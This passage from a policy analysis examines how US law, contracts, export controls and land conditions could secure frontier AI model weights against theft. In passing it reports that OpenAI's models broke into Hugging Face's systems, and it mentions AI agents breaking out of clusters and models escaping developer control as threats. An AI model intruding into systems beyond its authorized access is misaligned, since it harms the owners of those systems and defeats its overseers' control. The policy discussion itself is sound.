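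The drafters recognize this weakness and ask in Appendix A whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. For customers and officials it mostly does not, because it adds little to the developer's word. It is more useful inside the company, where someone senior has to go through the requirements and sign for them. Government accreditation can also fail, as Microsoft's use of poorly qualified escorts showed, but an outside official is at least not trying to launch a product.

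Developers could close much of this gap cheaply, since buildings are relatively easy for an outsider to check. An uncleared engineer can measure whether a rack weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, time the guards' response to an alarm and look for openings above a ceiling. The engineer may not know whether 100 decibels is enough to defeat a particular intelligence service, but the task force has already chosen that figure. The chief security officer could keep the same role and attach the engineer's report, including a list of exceptions. SCIF accreditation letters already record approved waivers and the standards the room does not meet.

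Neither self-accreditation nor a private inspection would give a developer the right to store classified documents, even in a facility built exactly like a SCIF, because storage depends on the government's need and approval. If an agency wanted to leave a classified threat report with the developer's security team, it would have to keep the report somewhere else.

### Private vetting in place of clearances

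The draft also replaces government clearances with the company's own vetting. Employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire for national security positions, and the company checks it against sources a private employer can lawfully use. For the two highest of its five sensitivity levels, the company also interviews employees and people who know them. The drafters consider this the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government clearance.

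A company's own vetting falls short mainly in detecting spies. The company can find a criminal conviction or a false degree, but it cannot search intelligence files to learn that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign service. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while lying to an employer is usually only grounds for dismissal. Agencies can also require lie-detector tests, which federal law bars most private employers from requiring, though experts dispute how well the tests work.

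Private vetting also gives the employer far more personal information. For an ordinary clearance, the employer may review an employee's SF-86 only to check that it is complete, and the government decides whether to grant the clearance. Under the SL5 draft, a company would collect the answers and use them to judge its staff. It would also have to guard the files, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to find employees with debts or vulnerable relatives abroad. The government failed to protect its own files from hackers, who stole background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management in a breach disclosed in 2015.

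State laws, including those of California and Illinois, add further limits. California's privacy act, the CPRA, gives employees a right to learn what personal information their employer holds, with exceptions. The state's law on investigative reports, the ICRAA, requires notice and written permission before an employer obtains an outside investigator's report on an applicant's character. Illinois's BIPA requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which matters if secure doors use them. These laws regulate vetting more than they forbid it, so a developer can probably comply with careful notices and consent forms. But it is harder to investigate a suspected insider secretly when that person may be entitled to request their file.

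The task force has since given government vetting a larger role. In the web edition of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to screen people with unescorted access to weight enclaves. In the first, a formal partnership, the government investigates staff and decides who passes. The task force thinks this gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal authority. In the second, the company runs its own scheme, which would benefit greatly from government information but could start without it.

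The partnership could draw on two existing programs. The United States already requires nuclear power plants to fingerprint workers who have unescorted access and send the prints to the FBI for a criminal-records check, although most of these workers never handle classified information. Under the UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), government-accredited contractors can sponsor their own employees for national security vetting. A US law could combine the two by letting an accredited developer nominate its weight custodians and having the government check them against its own records. The government would have to decide what to do when it could not reveal why someone had failed, since the employee might lose her job without being able to contest the reason.

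Checks also go out of date. The draft's rescreening intervals of 13 to 18 months are much shorter than the government's traditional five years for Top Secret clearances and ten for Secret. But FedRAMP notes that some agencies have replaced those renewals with ongoing monitoring, called continuous vetting. A private employer could monitor its staff this way only with the records it can lawfully obtain.

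The strongest argument for keeping some private route is that many of the developers' technical staff are foreign, though the companies do not routinely publish the proportion. A citizenship rule would be especially disruptive where two people must approve an action. If four members of a ten-person team are foreign, the rule would remove 40 percent of the possible approvers but two-thirds of the possible pairs, leaving 15 of 45.

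A developer that adopted such a rule by choice could also break the law. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers generally may not refuse to hire refugees and many permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. For cloud services, FedRAMP has proposed only that providers clearly document any nationality requirements for outside personnel. Even the SCIF rules, which are stricter about access to secrets, allow permanent residents to work on construction if the accrediting official ensures that documented safeguards are in place.

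Screening foreign staff as thoroughly as citizens is difficult partly because the records a company would need may belong to the government it is worried about. That government can also threaten an employee's parents after she has passed every check. Citizens with relatives abroad can be pressured in the same way. Vetting reduces the number of people in both groups whom a foreign intelligence service can recruit, but the company still needs technical limits on what any one of them can take.

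## Voluntary, a condition of contracts, or required by law

Even an assessor with the right skills and clearances needs access to the developer's buildings and systems. No federal law yet grants that access, so a developer can refuse to have its weight security examined. The government could ask developers to allow assessments voluntarily, write assessment requirements into contracts, make assessments a condition of something else developers want, or require them by law.

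| Means | Companies affected | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Any company that chooses to adopt it | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six signatories | Embarrassment, but no legal penalty |
| Defense contract | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Defense Department | Loss of the contract |
| Condition on chips, land or permits | Companies that want the benefit | Loss of the benefit |
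| Statute | Every company that meets the law's definition | Fines or court orders, depending on the law |

### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

A developer can adopt RAND's SL3 controls or the SL5 draft without anyone's permission, but it can also adopt only the convenient parts and choose who checks them. The main attraction of a voluntary standard is that a company can start work before Congress agrees on definitions.

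Anthropic acted voluntarily in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This is a sacrifice for a company in a race, because a rival that does not pause may gain six weeks on it. But Anthropic itself will decide whether its progress is good enough.

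The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is a joint promise that is not legally enforceable. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. That matters for weight security because developers keep copies of their models in commercial clouds, and Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest.

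Each signatory agreed to set up four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor's job is to assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The scope of the audit therefore depends on the internal controls, which monitor the capabilities and alignment of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems. "Cybersecurity" here refers to threats from the models, and the four layers do not mention protecting the weights from theft.

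A company could therefore keep its promise without letting the auditor see who can copy its weights. Some of the work would overlap, since the permissions and logs that stop an AI agent from breaking out of a cluster also help stop an employee from stealing a model. An auditor who examined them for one purpose could report on the other, but only if the company asked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that had little in common.

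The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. They could use those meetings to add weight security to the audit and adopt RAND's SL3 controls as the common test. That would cost the government nothing and cover most of the leading American developers.

Critics had already rejected voluntary promises as insufficient before the accord. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow their own security and safety commitments. The accord gives a company's board a way to find out but does not require the board to tell anyone else what it learns.

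### The executive order's review of capabilities

The government already has a process for examining frontier models before release, but it is separate from accreditation. Executive Order 14409, signed by Trump on June 2, 2026, says developers may give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version, according to Fortune (2026).

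The review measures what a model can do, and reviewers could complete it without learning how the developer stores the weights. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu explains that agencies are building a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. A model that is very good at finding flaws in power-plant software would presumably meet the standard whether its developer keeps the weights in a shielded enclave or on a researcher's laptop.

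Accreditation would examine the enclave or the laptop. Testing the model and accrediting its security could still support each other, because an official who knew that a model was dangerous would have a reason to ask how well its developer guarded it. If the agencies test a model on their own computers, they create another copy to protect.

Liu's main concern is that one official both sets the standard and applies it. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as agencies do under FedRAMP. The centers have secure facilities, staff who know the agencies' work, and contracts that restrict outside business, so they do not depend on developers for money. Liu wants them to assess capabilities, but the same qualities would suit them to assess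 weight security, and using them would ease the shortage of qualified firms.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would make NSA reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30, and a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Reviewers would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would make this capability review a legal duty but would not require a security assessment, so a developer could pass without showing anyone its access logs unless the NSA made security one of its recommendations.

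### Section 1513 and AI that the Pentagon buys

Contracts give officials more leverage, because a company that breaks the terms can lose money. Congress used them in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section, as archived in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, and then to require contractors to follow it.

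**Covered technology.** The framework applies to any AI system the department acquires and to "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". Congress explicitly lists model weights, source code, methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and software for testing trustworthiness. This scope is much broader than a federal cloud boundary. For the hypothetical developer with 500 copies of its model, the department could apply the framework to the training site and its 90 checkpoints as well as to the government enclave.

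The department could even argue that the 400 copies in commercial clouds are covered, because the developer made its government version by fine-tuning the same weights. It probably won't, because Congress told it to tailor contract requirements narrowly, where practicable, to the technology each company handles and the tasks it performs.

**Covered companies.** A company is covered if it has an agreement with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology. This includes a cloud company that only stores the weights. The definition may leave out a developer whose model reaches the Pentagon inside another company's product, since that developer may have no agreement with the department. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* predicts that the requirements will extend deep into the supply chain, as CMMC's do. That would bring in such developers if the department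 made its main contractors pass the terms on to their suppliers.

**The scale of harm.** Section 1513 also requires security proportional to the "national security or foreign policy risks" that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it, which ordinary accreditation does not. An official could therefore count the harm from a foreign state using stolen weights to attack a power grid, even if the department's own data and services were untouched. This broader reading is more convincing because Congress specifically addressed theft, though a contractor might object that the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI.

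The department must prioritize the most capable AI systems that may most interest attackers. The strictest requirements for these systems must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress thus chose the same branch of federal rules as the SL5 standard.

The word "similar" gives the department a lot of discretion. It does not make the weights classified or require clearances for the people who handle them. Congress also set no threshold for computing power or test results, so the department decides which systems are highly capable. Congress asked that, where feasible, any additional rules suit all the department's software, with special components for AI where needed. Rules that also suit payroll software would not include a bandwidth cap sized to a model's weights, so the protection of frontier models may depend mostly on those special components.

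**CMMC and the acquisition rules.** As far as feasible, the department must draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes the control catalogue, and build the framework as an extension of existing programs such as CMMC. This would save time, since CMMC already has assessors, levels and contract clauses. But CMMC covers the parts of a contractor's network that handle government information, and a training cluster may hold none. The department would need to make the presence of covered weights enough to trigger an assessment, or an assessor could apply the extended program correctly without ever examining the cluster.

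To bind contractors, the department must amend its supplement to the federal acquisition rules, known as DFARS, or take similar action. A contract clause can expose a developer to heavier penalties than a lost sale. Freshfields warns that companies could face claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and notes that the Justice Department regularly reached cybersecurity settlements with contractors in 2025. A developer would run this risk if it told the Pentagon that exporting a model required two approvals, knowing that one engineer could do it alone. Losing weights to a skilled spy would not be fraud if the developer had told the truth about its security.

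### The cost-benefit test

Before imposing these requirements, the department must consider their costs and benefits. Congress specifically told it to weigh slower AI development and deployment against lower risks to national security and to the department. The benefits include protection for the whole country, so a careful analysis would count the harm a thief could do outside the military.

The calculation itself is simple. A requirement is worth its cost if:

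reduction in the yearly chance of theft > yearly cost ÷ harm from a theft

Suppose a requirement costs $50 million a year in lost research time and a theft would do $10 billion of harm. The requirement is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure such a small change, because there is no record of similar thefts from which to estimate the odds. The developer can document its lost research time, but officials can only guess at the benefit, so those who already prefer speed will find it easy to justify a weak rule.

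The department's leaders seem to prefer speed. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast section 1513 with Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, in which he declares that "speed wins". In June, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress was at least as concerned about security as about delay, and they urge members of Congress to check that the department's analysis takes threats such as tampering seriously.

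As worded, the test applies when the department writes contract requirements. The instruction to give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems is in the separate part on the framework, so the department cannot use the test to leave its top tier out of the framework. It could, however, write a contract rule that places very few models in that tier.

### The missing update and the next defense act

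Congress set no deadline for the framework or for the contract rule, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. CMMC took almost six years to get from legislation to contracts. The only deadline in section 1513 is for a progress update to the congressional defense committees, due 180 days after enactment, on June 16, 2026.

Neither that update nor a draft of the framework is publicly known. Basumallik and colleagues listed the deadline in their July review and urged Congress to examine the update persistently, but did not report that it had arrived. The department may have delivered it privately, since the law requires it to inform only the committees. An outside developer planning a data center therefore has no way to learn which requirements the department is considering, although it must consult industry on the framework.

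The act for fiscal year 2027 has not filled in the details because Congress has not finished it. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported in November that Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the act at the same time as the defense budget. On December 1, lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

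Basumallik and colleagues describe AI provisions in the House and Senate versions on autonomous weapons, reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department, the use of AI agents, and competition among suppliers. They mention no change to section 1513. Congress could still add a deadline through a small amendment before the final vote, which would have a large effect.

Two neighboring provisions may also matter. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a department-wide method, by June 2027, for assessing AI models, including their compliance with FedRAMP. It covers the models and services the department uses, and its requirement to assess major systems exempts any that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research or testing. Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional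 Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That guidance could help any developer, with or without a defense contract, but no developer would have to follow it.

### Developers and models without a defense contract

Section 1513 imposes no duties on a frontier developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon, or on a defense contractor for models the Pentagon does not acquire. A company could sell the Pentagon last year's model and keep its newest one for internal research. The newest weights would be the better target for a foreign state, but no contract would require the company to protect them unless the two models shared code or other components covered by the rule.

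Developers can also walk away from defense work if the terms are too costly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy paper, puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on adopting commercial AI quickly at nearly $200 million. If four developers shared that money equally, each would receive about $50 million before expenses. If the required security reduced productivity by 5 percent, a developer with a $1 billion research budget would lose the same amount, so the contract would not pay for the security.

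Crowell & Moring argues the opposite: the department buys so much that its rules may become the standard across the market. This is most plausible for the large cloud companies, which sell the government many other things and would rather build all their data centers the same way. A developer with a large consumer business has less to lose by turning down the department's contracts. Military contracts may grow, and qualifying for classified work helps with marketing, but neither gives the department much power over a company today.

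The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates this gap only indirectly. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it was about contract terms, and the department's directive on autonomous weapons featured prominently. Because weight security was not the issue, the dispute shows that a developer and its military customer can fall out over something else, not that a developer escaped a security rule. If the duty to protect a model exists only in a contract, it ends when the contract does, while the weights remain just as dangerous.

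### Chips, land and permits

The government can also attach security conditions to benefits that developers need more than they need military customers. The Biden administration tried this with chips in January 2025. The Commerce Department's "AI diffusion rule" restricted sales of large numbers of AI chips to most countries and made buyers go through a strict verification process, according to IFP (2025). Data center operators that wanted approved status had to meet security requirements, including FedRAMP's High standard. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

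In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule therefore left no evidence on whether operators would have accepted its conditions or how well inspectors could have checked them.

An export rule is most useful abroad, where other methods are weakest. American assessors have no right to enter a data center in Southeast Asia, but an operator that needs American chips may agree to let them in. The rule does very little in the United States, because a developer that trains its model in Texas on chips bought domestically needs no export license for them, however poorly it guards the weights.

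The federal government is again pursuing chip controls, which determine who can use the chips but don't set requirements for guarding models. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of overseas data centers to rent restricted chips, Lau and colleagues report. Congress is also considering several export bills. In his November essay, Amodei supported three of the bills and separately called for strong security for model weights and algorithmic secrets, according to The National.

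IFP has suggested using export controls more flexibly, which could help with both. Chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse, such as a way to confirm their location, would face looser limits. The Commerce Department could reward other features in the same way. If accelerators that hide their memory from the host computer were easier to export, chipmakers would have a commercial reason to build them. The SL5 draft requires this hardware, but it is not yet available to buy.

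For domestic sites, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up permits, help finance power plants and give the projects priority for scarce equipment such as transformers. In return, companies would have to meet adapted versions of existing standards, including CMMC Level 3, FedRAMP High and NIST SP 800-171. IFP acknowledged that these standards are incomplete and poorly suited to stopping the most sophisticated attackers. It also wanted officials to help with security design, staff screening and break-in tests, and the Defense Department to run a pilot cluster at SL4.

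The proposal addresses the argument that security puts a company behind its rivals. If a faster permit lets a developer open a data center six months early, and each month of operation is worth $100 million, the permit is worth $600 million. That would pay for 12 years of extra security at $50 million a year. A company that accepted the extra security in exchange for the permit would therefore end up ahead of one that refused.

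But the bargain holds only while the government has something left to withhold. An agency can't easily revoke a permit once the building is finished, and a developer that found the rules irritating might then neglect them. A lease or loan is better because it lasts for years and can include a right of inspection. A condition on land covers only the site, however, and copies of the weights also go to offices and commercial clouds. An agency should therefore require the tenant to protect every copy, or the developer could comply with the lease and still lose the weights elsewhere. Developers that find private land and enough power would avoid the condition altogether.

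The federal government has offered land with security terms before. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure made security one of the conditions for building data centers on federal sites, but Trump revoked it that July. The Army already requires data centers on its land to have their own power plants, and it could require weight security too.

Senators could similarly amend a federal permitting bill to include a condition protecting the AI models in data centers. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill on November 9. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers.

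### Duties in federal and state law

A statute could cover every frontier developer, whoever its customers are and wherever it builds. The leading developers now say they want such a law, although their proposals are more specific about testing models than about protecting model weights.

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to require that "unreleased model weights" be protected against hackers and insiders. Large developers would hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the law, including their internal controls. Separately, firms certified by CAISI would carry out technical assessments, and the security of frontier models would be among the first subjects. This is close to an accreditation scheme, but it has no standard for how much protection is enough and no official who can refuse approval. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release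 and could recommend changes, but it could not block their release.

The term "unreleased weights" is ambiguous. If it means weights that the developer has not published, the duty covers ChatGPT's models for as long as they stay closed. If it means the weights of models that have not launched, protection would end on launch day, when the weights are still secret and just as worth stealing. OpenAI also asks companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", including unauthorized access to weights. Read literally, this would exclude the theft of a model's weights during training. Congress could fix both problems by applying the duties to every copy of a covered model that the developer has not deliberately published.

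OpenAI widened its request after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should require developers, the services that host and run models, and the businesses that use them to secure the systems they control. That would extend the requirement to the cloud companies that hold many copies of the weights.

Anthropic has given Congress a draft bill based on its own June framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover only companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

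These financial thresholds spare small companies, but they could miss a dangerous model. A young developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models. A foreign intelligence service would probably find that developer an easier target than a larger rival.

The enforcement power in Anthropic's bill is also better suited to stopping a dangerous release than to preventing a theft. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court can order a developer to switch off its service, but that would not disable a stolen copy in a foreign data center.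 To protect weights, the government needs to be able to act when an assessment finds poor security, before the weights are stolen.

Amodei later told Congress that auditors should have access like an employee's, which an assessor needs to test permissions and trace checkpoints. He also asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to train its successors, partly to allow time to improve security. That would be enough time to tighten access rules or repair faults that a red team had found, but not to build a shielded data center.

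*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a stronger role for government. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI within six months and specify the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal examiners do at large banks. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

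This scale is modeled on the federal system for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where containing the material is a central part of safety. Applied to AI, the scale would give officials the measure of public harm that the federal impact categories lack. The agencies would still need to say which attackers the safeguards at each level must stop. They could pair each hazard level with one of RAND's security levels, for example requiring SL3 for models that could help a criminal gang and SL5 for those that could shift the balance of power between states.

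States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its commitments, but the developer decides how ambitious they are. As enacted, the law treats unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy could steal the weights of a developer's best model and the developer would have no duty under that provision to report the theft.

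An outside audit would make such promises more reliable, but it would not require more protection than the company promised. If a company commits only to "industry-standard" protection, an auditor can confirm very little. OpenAI groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the foundation for a federal law, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. Any of these audit schemes would work better for model weights if lawmakers named a technical standard, such as SL3, for auditors to apply.

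Developers and advocates disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to replace state rules on frontier safety with one national framework, while ARI's coalition wants states to remain free to go further. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. Developers have a good case for uniform rules on weight security, since they cannot easily run one training cluster under several conflicting sets of access controls. But if Congress overrode state law and imposed only a general duty to be secure, states could not add the specific requirements that the federal law lacked.

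The strictest option would be to require an assessment before training begins. In the podcast episode *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies fix the risk of weight theft before they train more powerful models. He thinks it quite possible that China is already stealing weights, though no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Requiring security before training is right even if he is wrong about China, because the first checkpoint is worth protecting as soon as it exists. A company that had to pass before starting a large run would also have a strong reason to prepare early. But a shortage of assessors would then hold up the whole industry, so Congress would have to fund them first.

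Wiblin considers weight security one of the measures most likely to attract both parties. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump has opposed binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Supporters could instead attach the requirement to a defense authorization act, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Negotiators are already finishing the act for fiscal year 2027, and the next one would normally become law around the end of 2027.
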